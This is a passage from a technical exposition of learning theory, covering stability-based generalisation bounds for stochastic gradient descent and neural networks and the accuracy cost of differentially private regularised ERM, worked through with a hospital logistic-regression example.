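Qianqian Lei, Soham Bonnerjee and colleagues extended the theory to such cases in 2026. They let the limit on the effect of a replacement be random and require only that some of its moments be finite. The probability of a large gap then has two parts. One falls exponentially with the gap's size, as for bounded losses, and the other falls only as a power of it. Stability alone cannot remove the slower part. If the squared costs have a tail at least as heavy as a power law, so does the average squared error over $n$ patients, even for an estimate fixed in advance.

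## Do the bounds hold for gradient descent and neural networks?

Most of the rules considered so far return the exact minimiser of some objective, or a point very close to it. In practice people usually run an iterative method for as long as they can afford and keep whatever parameters it has reached. The standard choice is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At step $t$ it picks one training example $z_{i_t}$ at random and moves a short distance down the slope of the loss on that example:

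$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla f(w_t; z_{i_t}).$$

If a step leaves $W$, the learner moves back to the nearest point of $W$. The run may end far from any minimum, so the curvature argument for regularised ERM does not apply. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) showed that SGD can still be stable, using a proof that analyses the sequence of updates rather than the final point.

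### Two runs that differ in one record

Suppose we run SGD on two samples that differ in one example, from the same starting point and with the same random choices of position. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps.

With probability $1 - 1/n$, a step uses an example that both samples share, so both runs take a gradient step on the same function $g$. Suppose $g$ is convex and $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Then

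$$\langle \nabla g(w) - \nabla g(w'),\, w - w'\rangle \;\ge\; \frac1\beta\|\nabla g(w) - \nabla g(w')\|^2,$$

and expanding the square of the new distance gives

$$\|(w - \eta\nabla g(w)) - (w' - \eta\nabla g(w'))\|^2 \;\le\; \|w - w'\|^2 - \eta\left(\tfrac2\beta - \eta\right)\|\nabla g(w) - \nabla g(w')\|^2.$$

If $\eta \le 2/\beta$, the step is non-expansive, meaning that the distance cannot grow. Moving back to the nearest point of a convex set is also non-expansive.

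With probability $1/n$, the step uses the position where the samples differ. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_t L$, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta_t L$. On average over the random choices, each step therefore adds at most $2\eta_t L/n$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_T \le \frac{2L}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t, \qquad \gamma \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t.$$

For the hospital's logistic loss, $L = 1$ and $\beta = 1/4$, so any step size up to 8 is allowed. With ten thousand patients and steps of 0.01, one pass over the data gives $\gamma \le 0.02$ and ten passes give $\gamma \le 0.2$. The bound has the same form as $2L^2/(\lambda n)$ for regularised ERM, with the sum of the step sizes in place of $1/\lambda$. Stopping early therefore tightens the bound as a larger penalty would, and one pass with steps of 0.01 gives the same bound as a penalty with $\lambda = 0.01$.

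Returning the average of the vectors along the path roughly halves the bound, to $\eta T L^2/n$ for a constant step size. If the run starts at distance at most $D$ from the empirical minimiser, the standard bound on the optimisation error is $D^2/(2\eta T) + \eta L^2/2$. Adding the two and choosing the best $\eta$ bounds the expected excess risk by

$$\frac{DL}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{n + 2T}{T}}.$$

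With $D = L = 1$ and ten thousand patients, the bound is 0.0173 after one pass and 0.0145 after ten, and it never falls below 0.0141. The step size must shrink as the number of passes grows, from 0.0058 for one pass to 0.0007 for ten. The classical analysis of a single pass gives a smaller bound, 0.01, because it assumes that every step uses a fresh example. The stability bound still holds after the first pass, when examples are reused and the classical analysis no longer applies.

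*Stability of SGD* (2021) gives lower bounds that match the upper bounds for convex, strongly convex and non-convex losses, so an analysis that ignores the data cannot improve the upper bounds by much.

### With more curvature, and without convexity

If the loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example shrinks the distance between the runs by a factor of $1 - \eta\lambda$. The replaced example still adds $2\eta L/n$ per step on average. The two effects balance at a distance of $2L/(\lambda n)$, so $\gamma \le 2L^2/(\lambda n)$ after any number of steps. The same bound holds for the exact regularised minimiser.

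Without convexity, a step on a shared example can push the runs apart by a factor of up to $1 + \eta\beta$. Over many steps, these factors can multiply to $e^{\beta\sum\eta_t}$, which is hopeless for a constant step size. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage with steps of at most $c/t$, whose sum grows only logarithmically. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until SGD first picks the replaced example, which happens within the first $t_0$ steps with probability at most $t_0/n$. By the time the runs separate, the steps are usually already small. For losses between 0 and 1 the result is

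$$\gamma \;\le\; \frac{1 + 1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{1/(\beta c+1)}\,T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}.$$

With $\beta = c = L = 1$ and ten passes over ten thousand examples, the bound is 0.09. If $\beta$ is 100 and $c$ is still 1, it rises to about 9, which is useless. Reducing $c$ to 0.01 makes the bound small again, but the step sizes then add up to only 0.12 over all hundred thousand updates, so the parameters can move at most 0.12 from where they started.

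Several common practices in network training improve the constants. Clipping large gradients caps $L$, and weight decay with coefficient $\mu$ replaces $\beta$ with $\beta - \mu$, although this matters only if $\mu$ is comparable with $\beta$.

Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over the whole sample at every step, so changing one training example can affect the run from the first step. In the earlier non-convex example on $[-1, 1]$, a run that starts at 0 takes its first step left or right according to the majority sign and then keeps going the same way. If a single training example decides the majority, it still determines where the run ends.

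### Momentum

Many implementations of SGD add momentum. In Polyak's version, the learner keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, $m_t = \theta m_{t-1} + \nabla f(w_t; z_{i_t})$, and moves by $-\eta m_t$. With $\theta = 0.9$, each gradient eventually contributes ten times as much movement as it would without momentum, and the replaced example keeps pushing the two runs apart for many steps after SGD picks it. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation.

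For smooth convex losses, Lei and colleagues proved in 2026 that momentum worsens stability by a factor of order $1/(1-\theta)^{3/2}$, which is constant for any fixed $\theta$ below 1. The factor is about 32 at $\theta = 0.9$ and 1,000 at $\theta = 0.99$. With suitable step sizes, both Polyak's and Nesterov's versions of momentum still reach an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt n$, the best possible rate.

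Their result uses on-average model stability, a weaker notion than uniform stability that Lei and Ying (2020) introduced in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*. A rule has on-average model stability $\epsilon$ if replacing one example moves its output by a root-mean-square distance of at most $\epsilon$, where the mean is over both samples from $D$ and the position of the replaced example. The exponential growth that Attia and Koren describe for Nesterov's method concerns the worst pair of samples, so the two results do not conflict.

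### Losses with corners

Smoothness matters because a corner in the loss can push two runs apart even when both take a step on the same example. For example, suppose $g(w) = |w|$ and the two runs are at $0.001$ and $-0.001$. The slopes there are $+1$ and $-1$, so a gradient step with step size $0.01$ moves the runs to $-0.009$ and $0.009$, nine times as far apart as before. The hinge loss of a support vector machine has such a corner.

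*Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) bounds how far apart such steps can drive two runs. On a shared example, convexity still guarantees that the difference in gradients has a non-negative inner product with the difference in parameters, so the squared distance grows by at most $4\eta^2L^2$ per step. Over $T$ steps, this allows a distance of up to $2\eta L\sqrt T$, plus the replaced example's contribution. The table gives the paper's bounds on the distance for $L = 1$ and a set of radius 1. The last column takes $n = T = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.01$.

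| Method | Upper bound on the distance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | $4\eta\sqrt T + 4\eta T/n$ | 4.04 |
| SGD, examples drawn with replacement | $4\min\{1, T/n\}\,\eta\sqrt T + 4\eta T/n$ | 4.04 |
| SGD, examples in a fixed order | $2\min\{1, T/n\}\,\eta\sqrt T + 4\eta T/n$ | 2.04 |

No two points of the set are more than 2 apart, so all three values are useless, whereas the bound for smooth losses is 0.02. Bassily and colleagues also prove lower bounds of the same order, so a better proof could improve these values only by a constant factor. In their construction, all records but one have the loss $\max\{0, w_1, \dots, w_d\}$, and the remaining record adds a tiny slope that favours positive coordinates. Without that record, gradient descent starts at the origin and never moves. When the record is included, the first step makes every coordinate slightly positive,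 and each later step lowers the largest coordinate by $\eta$. After $T$ steps, the two runs are about $\eta\sqrt T$ apart.

The remedy is to take much smaller steps and many more of them. With $\eta = n^{-3/2}$ and $T = n^2$, both terms in the stability bound and the optimisation error are of order $1/\sqrt n$. For ten thousand examples, that means steps of one millionth and ten thousand passes over the data. (The same schedule, with noise added to each step, gives a private learner.)

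### One example at a time, or all of them at once

An algorithm can be unstable without overfitting. In the construction above, both runs end at vectors with nearly the same population risk. A single pass of SGD is just as unstable, yet has a small excess risk by the classical analysis. It was therefore unclear whether full-batch gradient descent could match SGD's excess risk.

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, proved that it cannot. They combined the unstable construction with the unrecorded coordinates on which ERM fails. Each record contributes a tiny slope that weakly pushes up the coordinates it is missing and strongly pushes down the coordinates it contains. Averaged over the sample, these slopes push up only the coordinates missing from every record. The first full-batch step therefore makes exactly those coordinates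 positive, and the later steps push them down one by one. The run ends at distance about $\eta\sqrt T$ from the origin, entirely along directions that add nothing to the training loss but a great deal to the loss on new data. SGD uses one record per step, and the few records used in its early steps do not determine which coordinates are missing from the whole sample.

The excess risk of full-batch descent on this problem is at least of order $\eta\sqrt T + 1/(\eta T)$ for any step size. Reducing it to $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^4$ steps, compared with $1/\tau^2$ for SGD. For $\tau = 0.01$ and ten thousand examples, ignoring constants, SGD takes ten thousand steps of one gradient each, while full-batch descent takes a hundred million steps of ten thousand gradients each. The original construction needed a dimension exponential in $n$, but Livni later reduced this to a multiple of $n$.

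Amir and colleagues also studied explicit regularisation. They added the penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ and ran full-batch gradient descent with the usual step sizes for strongly convex objectives, $2/(\lambda(t+1))$. The excess risk can still be of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt T) + \lambda$, so reducing it to $\tau$ again requires about $1/\tau^4$ steps. This does not contradict the theorem on regularised ERM, which concerns the exact minimiser. A point whose regularised objective is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum can be $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ away from the minimiser, and after $T$ steps the guaranteed $\epsilon$ is only of order $1/(\lambda T)$. The penalty therefore prevents overfitting only if training continues until it reaches an accuracy of about $\tau^2$, whereas without the penalty, training for too long harms stability.

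The theorem covers a particular schedule of step sizes, and Amir and colleagues left open whether some other gradient method could match the regularised minimiser's guarantee in $1/\tau^2$ steps. The result also requires a loss with corners. For smooth losses, full-batch descent is as stable as SGD by the same non-expansiveness argument, and about 200 steps were enough to find the hospital's penalised minimiser.

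Taking tiny steps in gradient descent does not, in general, amount to implicitly minimising a penalised objective. Amir and colleagues cite work by Assaf Dauber and others showing that no penalty chosen independently of the data distribution accounts for the solutions that gradient descent finds.

### The second pass

After one pass, SGD has seen every record, so it might lose its advantage. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that it can do so at once. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order

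$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt T,$$

the same as for full-batch descent. With the step size $1/\sqrt n$ that is ideal for one pass, the excess risk can go from order $1/\sqrt n$ to a constant after a single extra pass. This happens with probability at least 1/2 and for any order of the examples, reshuffled or not. If SGD draws examples with replacement, the same bounds hold after about $n\log n$ steps.

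The construction uses Feldman's loss, which has a bad vector with minimal empirical risk, and adds a term that steers training towards that vector. Since the bad vector depends on the whole sample, the steering can work only once the parameters contain information about every example. With ten thousand examples, the problem has about five million dimensions.

A learner who wants more passes over a loss with corners must shrink the steps. The best choice is $\eta = T^{-3/4}$, which gives an excess risk of order $T^{-1/4}$. For two passes over ten thousand examples, the two terms add up to 0.17, ignoring constants, which is far worse than the 0.01 from stopping after one pass. By contrast, for the hospital's logistic loss, which is smooth, two passes with steps of 0.01 still guarantee an expected excess risk below 0.03.

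The paper also shows that after one pass at the usual step size, the output can have a population risk close to the best possible while its empirical risk is above the minimum by a constant. Such a model does worse on its training data than on new data. Stability bounds limit the gap in either direction, so they cannot explain why one pass works. From the second pass onward, these bounds give the right rate, and the classical analysis no longer applies. Vansover-Hager and colleagues do not know how fast the damage builds up during the second pass, or whether it can occur for linear predictors, where uniform convergence keeps the gap small.

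### Networks that fit random labels

The results for convex losses are consistent with each other, but a neural network's training loss is not convex. The best-known argument that stability cannot explain why networks generalise comes from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same architecture, optimiser and settings.

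Training took only slightly longer with random labels than with the true ones, even though random labels leave nothing to learn. The table shows results in per cent, without weight decay or random cropping. Every network in it also reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
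| Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

On ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels. The small networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

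The supremum in $\gamma$ runs over all samples, including those with random labels, so $\gamma$ is the same whether the labels are true or random. The expected gap is at most $\gamma$ under every distribution, including one that gives photographs random labels. For Inception the gap with random labels is about 0.90, so $\gamma$ must be at least about 0.90. No argument based on uniform stability can therefore give a bound below about 0.90 for the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14.

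This argument is sound, and it applies beyond neural networks. A method with a small $\gamma$ cannot fit noise. The hospital's regularised regression, for example, has $\gamma = 0.01$, so its expected gap would be at most 0.01 even if coin tosses had decided the labels. Training that fits a network to random labels is therefore not uniformly stable, and no proof can show otherwise. The non-convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues is still true, but the small steps it assumes cannot describe training runs that fit random labels. The same experiment rules out uniform convergence over all the functions a network can represent, since a class that fits random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to its maximum.

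### Stability on the data at hand

Other experiments suggest that network training is fairly stable. Hardt and colleagues replaced one example in a real training set with a held-out one and trained on both versions with the same random seed. They did this with image classifiers on three datasets and with a language model. The distance between the two sets of parameters grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth, and it tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. When they placed the changed example at the start of training, the distance could grow much faster, as expected from the grace-period argument.

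These experiments change one example in an ordinary sample, whereas uniform stability allows the worst possible sample. Average replace-one stability is closer to what they measure, and it does depend on the labels. By the replace-one identity, it equals the expected generalisation gap, so it always accounts for the gap, but we learn something new only if we can bound it using quantities known without a test set. Zhang and colleagues remarked that this had proved difficult.

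*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) gives bounds that depend on the data and the starting point. For smooth convex losses, the bound depends on the excess risk of the starting point. If the gradients are not too noisy, starting with a quarter of the excess risk halves the leading term. For non-convex losses, the bound replaces the worst-case smoothness $\beta$ in the exponent with a quantity based on the average curvature at the starting point, and it includes the final population risk as a factor. A network that ends up with a high population risk, as it must when trained on random labels, therefore gets a worse bound. In their experiments, Kuzborskij and Lampert found the bound tighter than the worst-case one, and they suggested using it to choose among starting points, such as several pre-trained models.

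However, the theorem does not apply to the networks in the random-label experiment, which needed many passes to fit their labels. It covers a single pass with steps of $c/t$, where $c$ can be at most $1/(4(2\beta\ln T)^2)$. For $L = \beta = 1$ and ten thousand examples, $c$ is at most 0.00074 and the steps add up to at most 0.0072, so the loss on any example cannot change by more than that during training.

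Ending training in a flat region, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the training loss, does not guarantee good generalisation, even for smooth convex losses. The link to curvature fits the popular belief that networks generalise well in such regions, but *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) constructs a problem in which a perfectly flat minimum has constant population risk while a sharp one generalises optimally. The paper also studies sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that computes each gradient at a point a distance $r$ uphill from the current parameters. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, its population risk can be of order $\eta^2r^2T$. With the largest sensible step size and ten thousand steps, an $r$ of order 0.01 is enough to make this risk constant on problems where ordinary gradient descent does well.

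On-average model stability offers a more promising reply. For any non-negative $\beta$-smooth loss, convex or not, a lemma of Lei and Ying states that for every $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[F(A(S)) - F_S(A(S))] \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\,F_S(A(S)) + \frac{\beta + \rho}{2}\,\epsilon^2.$$

If the model fits its training data perfectly, we can let $\rho$ shrink to zero, and the gap is at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. The random-label experiment implies only that $\epsilon$ must be large when the labels are random, so $\epsilon$ may still be small on true labels. We still lack a proof that it is small for a real network on real data.

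### Homogeneous networks

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove a theorem that covers many passes and realistic step sizes. They consider networks whose output is multiplied by $c^H$ when all the weights are multiplied by $c$. Networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max\{0, t\}$, have this property if they have no offsets. For these networks, the sign of the output, and so the predicted class, depends only on the direction of the weight vector.

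This allows larger steps. For $H = 3$, a step of size $\eta$ changes the direction of the weights as much as a step of size $\eta\|w\|$ would on the unit sphere. The loss is $\max\{0, -y\hat y\}$, where $\hat y$ is the output. As long as its average stays positive, training shrinks the weights roughly like $1/\sqrt t$. Steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ therefore act on the direction like steps of order $1/t$, as the non-convex stability proof requires. Over a hundred thousand updates, steps of $1/t$ add up to 12 and steps of $1/\sqrt t$ to about 630. When Ma and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, the larger steps sped up training and improved test accuracy.

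The theorem does not cover networks that fit their training labels perfectly, like those in the random-label experiment. It assumes noisy labels, so that the smallest possible population loss on the unit sphere is positive, and it requires the training loss to stay above half that loss throughout. Some condition like this is necessary, because if the training loss falls below half the smallest population loss, the generalisation gap is at least half the smallest population loss. But a binary classifier that gets every training example right has a training loss of exactly 0. The theorem therefore rightly excludes a network that has memorised random labels, but it also excludes one that has fitted true but slightly noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well. The second case most needs explaining, since every network in the table above fitted its true labels perfectly.

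### Which assumptions fail for large models

Even a two-layer network with one weight per layer violates most of the conditions. Suppose it predicts $w_1w_2x$, with squared loss and one example, $x = y = 1$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both fit perfectly, but their midpoint $(0, 0)$ has loss 1, so the loss is not convex. The slope with respect to $w_1$ grows without limit as $w_2$ grows, so the loss is not Lipschitz either.

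| Assumption | What it does in the proofs | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Stops shared examples from pushing the runs apart | Fails with two or more layers |
| Smoothness | Limits how far a shared example can push them apart | Fails at the corners of ReLU units |
| Lipschitz loss | Limits what the replaced example adds | Fails unless something bounds the weights or clips the gradients |
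| Steps of order $1/t$ | Keep the expansion from growing exponentially | Too slow for practical training |
| Gradient noise with bounded variance | Controls the data-dependent terms | Doubtful |

The last entry is motivated by measurements of gradient noise in deep networks, which sometimes show extreme values far more often than a bounded variance would suggest. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the noise has a finite $p$-th moment for some $p$ between 1 and 2. Their bound contains a stability term and an error of order $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. For ten thousand examples, this error is 0.01 at $p = 2$ and 0.046 at $p = 1.5$. However, they bound the difference between the gradients of the two risks rather than between the risks themselves. A small population gradient shows that the parameters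 are near a stationary point, which might still be a poor solution, like $(0, 0)$ in the two-weight network.

Any valid bound on the uniform stability $\gamma$ for the Inception runs must be about 0.90 or more, so it guarantees almost nothing about test accuracy. The data-dependent theorems avoid this problem but do not cover those runs. Kuzborskij and Lampert's results require a single pass, those of Ma and colleagues require an imperfect fit, and those of Chen and colleagues bound gradients. Computing a bound from measured distances like those of Hardt and colleagues also requires a value for $\beta$, which a network with corners does not have.

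Lei and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that stability gives optimal rates for some neural networks, but a rate does not specify the constants. The rival explanation, uniform convergence, is no more settled. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) judge that, after much investigation, it remains unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks at all.

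## How accurate is a regularised learner after privacy noise is added?

For regularised ERM, the distance bound $2L/(\lambda n)$ holds for every pair of samples that differ in one record, however unlikely those samples are. Guaranteeing confidentiality requires a worst-case bound like this, although such bounds are not very informative about neural networks. If the hospital publishes its fitted weights, someone who already knows every patient's record except Ann's can refit the model with each possible record for Ann and see which one reproduces the published weights. Adding random noise to the weights prevents this but makes the model less accurate.

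### Differential privacy and the Gaussian mechanism

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. A randomised rule $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta_{\text{priv}})$-differentially private if

$$P(A(S) \in E) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(S') \in E) + \delta_{\text{priv}}$$

for every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and every set $E$ of outputs. Leaving $\delta_{\text{priv}}$ aside, changing Ann's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.11 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and by at most 2.72 when $\varepsilon = 1$. The allowance $\delta_{\text{priv}}$ must be far below $1/n$. Otherwise a rule that picks one patient at random and publishes the whole record would count as private, since it satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 1/n$.

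Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009) point out in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that publishing the exact minimiser is not private for any $\varepsilon$. If replacing Ann's record moves the minimiser at all, the original minimiser is published with probability 1 under the original sample and 0 under the changed one. Stability limits how far the minimiser moves, and noise has to hide that movement.

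The sensitivity $\Delta$ is the farthest the output can move when one record changes. The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent normal random number to each coordinate of the output, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta_{\text{priv}})}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$, this is $5.30\,\Delta$. To see why that is enough, suppose the outputs on $S$ and $S'$ are $\Delta$ apart before the noise, and let $\xi_1$ be the component of the noise along the line joining them. The ratio of the two probability densities at the published point is

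$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta\,\xi_1}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This exceeds $e$ only if $\xi_1$ is more than 5.2 standard deviations above zero, which has probability about $10^{-7}$, well within the allowance. Only one direction matters for this pair of samples, but we don't know in advance which pair an attacker will compare, so every coordinate needs noise.

The general proof of this formula assumes $\varepsilon < 1$. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) uses a different formula that works for every positive $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it gives $5.08\,\Delta$, so the classical value is slightly larger than necessary.

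For regularised ERM we already have the sensitivity, because the distance bound is a bound on $\Delta$. The same lemma therefore fixes the uniform stability and the noise:

$$\Delta \le \frac{2L}{\lambda n}, \qquad \gamma \le L\Delta \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{2L\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta_{\text{priv}})}}{\lambda n\varepsilon}.$$

### Bias, instability and noise

Let $\tilde w$ be the noisy vector, moved back to the nearest point of $W$ if the noise has pushed it out. This last step preserves privacy, because it uses nothing except the noisy vector. It also cannot take $\tilde w$ farther from $\hat w_\lambda$. The noise has an average length of at most $\sigma\sqrt d$, and the population risk changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so

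$$\mathbb{E}\,F(\tilde w) - F(w^\star) \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\lambda B^2}{2}}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}}_{\text{instability}} + \underbrace{\frac{2L^2\sqrt{2d\log(1.25/\delta_{\text{priv}})}}{\lambda n\varepsilon}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first two terms are the bound for regularised ERM without privacy. The noise term has the same dependence on $\lambda$ as the instability term but is larger by a factor of

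$$q = \frac{\sqrt{2d\log(1.25/\delta_{\text{priv}})}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Balancing the bias against the other two terms gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2L}{B}\sqrt{\frac{1+q}{n}}, \qquad\text{where the bound is}\qquad 2LB\sqrt{\frac{1+q}{n}}.$$

When $n = 100{,}000$, $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$ and $L = B = 1$, the value of $q$ is about 53 and the bound is 0.0465, compared with 0.0063 without privacy. A sample of about 1,850 would give the same 0.0465 bound without privacy.

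| $\lambda$ | Bias | Instability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0063 (best without privacy) | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.168 | 0.174 |
| 0.0465 (best with privacy) | 0.0232 | 0.0004 | 0.0228 | 0.0465 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0053 | 0.105 |

A learner that adds noise but keeps the penalty chosen for learning without noise gets a bound almost four times as large as necessary. Raising $\lambda$ sevenfold makes the minimiser less sensitive, which cuts the noise sevenfold and lowers the bound by more than the extra bias raises it. At the new optimum, about half of the bound is bias, so much of the increase due to privacy comes from the heavier penalty and not from the noise directly.

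The dimension $d$ appears in this bound because the noise has $d$ coordinates. The bound without privacy does not depend on the dimension and holds even in a Hilbert space. The dependence is a particular problem for kernel methods, whose predictors can belong to an infinite-dimensional space. A more basic problem is that publishing a kernel classifier in the usual form reveals patients' measurements, because the classifier is a weighted combination of functions centred on the training points. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the kernel with $D$ randomly chosen features and training a private linear classifier on those. They warn that an accurate approximation may need a very large $D$, which adds a lot of noise.

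### When the noise does less harm

The noise term bounds the worst-case effect of noise on the loss. If the loss is $\beta$-smooth, a smaller term suffices. The noise has mean zero, so its first-order effect on the risk averages out, and the curvature adds at most $\beta\sigma^2d/2$. (This requires leaving out the final projection, and the loss must be smooth outside $W$ too.) With $\beta = 1/4$ and the other numbers as before, the best penalty is about 0.0099 and the bound falls from 0.0465 to 0.0084. In general, privacy then adds a term of order $(\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})}/(n\varepsilon))^{2/3}$ to the bound, the rate that Lowy and Razaviyayn obtained for smooth convex losses.

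The factor $d$ is unnecessary in the hospital's logistic regression. The loss on a patient depends on the weights only through the score $\langle w, x\rangle$, and the noise changes this score by $\langle \xi, x\rangle$, a single normal random variable with standard deviation at most $\sigma$. The expected increase in risk is therefore at most $\sigma^2/8$. With 100,000 patients and $\lambda = 0.0063$, $\sigma^2/8$ is 0.00004, so the privacy noise hardly affects the risk bound.

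That conclusion depends heavily on $B = 1$. If a good classifier needs a long weight vector, the penalty has to be small, and a small penalty requires a lot of noise. Experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues show how much this can matter on real data.

### Noise in the output or in the objective

Chaudhuri and colleagues studied the strict form of privacy, with $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 0$. Normal noise cannot achieve this, because the density ratio has no upper limit. For output perturbation they instead add a vector $b$ in a random direction, with density proportional to

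$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda n\varepsilon}{2}\|b\|\right).$$

When $L = 1$, replacing a record changes the $b$ needed to reach a given output by at most $2/(\lambda n)$, so the density changes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The average length of this noise is $d\Delta/\varepsilon$, compared with at most $\sqrt d\,\sigma$ for the Gaussian mechanism. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$, the Gaussian noise is shorter on average in more than 28 dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, the average length is about $530\,\Delta$ for the Gaussian noise and $10{,}000\,\Delta$ for the other.

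Their proof requires a differentiable loss. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) shows that output perturbation works without this condition for every bounded, convex, Lipschitz problem, as expected from the distance bound.

Their other method, objective perturbation, adds the noise before minimising. It draws a random vector $b$ and returns the minimiser of

$$F_S(w) + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 + \frac1n\langle b, w\rangle.$$

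The privacy proof runs backwards from the output. At the minimiser the gradient is zero, so the published $w$ and the data determine exactly which $b$ the algorithm drew. Replacing one record changes this $b$ by at most 2 in length, so the probability of drawing it changes by a limited factor. There is a second effect, because the replacement also changes how much the map from $b$ to $w$ stretches or compresses small regions. If the second derivative of the loss in the score is at most $c$, this contributes a factor of at most $(1 + c/(\lambda n))^2$. The algorithm therefore reserves part of its privacy budget for the second effect and draws $b$ using the remainder,

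$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon - 2\log\left(1 + \frac{c}{\lambda n}\right).$$

If $\varepsilon'$ would be zero or negative, the algorithm increases the penalty and uses $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/2$.

Objective perturbation usually reduces accuracy less than output perturbation because the curvature of the empirical risk limits the effect of its noise. In a direction where the risk curves sharply, adding a random linear term to the objective moves the minimiser only a little. Output perturbation adds noise of the same size in every direction, regardless of curvature. For logistic loss, where $c = 1/4$, and $\lambda = 0.01$, the paper's bound on the increase in penalised empirical risk is about 13 times as large for output perturbation as for objective perturbation.

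The difference also affects the number of examples needed, $n$. Let $\tau$ be the target excess risk relative to a comparison vector of length at most $B$, and suppose the guarantee may fail with probability $2\delta$. For logistic regression, $n$ must exceed a constant times the largest expression in the relevant row. The last column omits the constant and uses $B = 1$, $d = 100$, $\tau = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

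| Method | Expressions | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | $\frac{B^2\log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2}$ | 46,000 |
| Objective perturbation | $\frac{B^2\log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2},\;\; \frac{B^2}{\tau\varepsilon},\;\; \frac{B\,d\log(d/\delta)}{\tau\varepsilon}$ | 921,000 |
| Output perturbation | $\frac{B^2\log(1/\delta)}{\tau^2},\;\; \frac{B\,d\log(d/\delta)}{\tau\varepsilon},\;\; \frac{B^2d\log(d/\delta)}{\tau^{3/2}\varepsilon}$ | 9,210,000 |

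For a small enough $\tau$, the requirement without privacy dominates all three rows, so privacy increases the requirement by only a constant factor. Output perturbation does even worse when the comparison vector is long, because its largest expression grows with $B^2$, while the dimension-dependent expression for objective perturbation grows only with $B$.

### From the noisy objective to new patients

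The privacy noise raises the penalised empirical risk by a known amount, but the table is about population risk. Chaudhuri and colleagues make the connection with a decomposition that Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro published in 2008. Let $F_\lambda(w) = F(w) + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ be the penalised population risk, and let $w_\lambda$ be its minimiser. For any comparison vector $u$,

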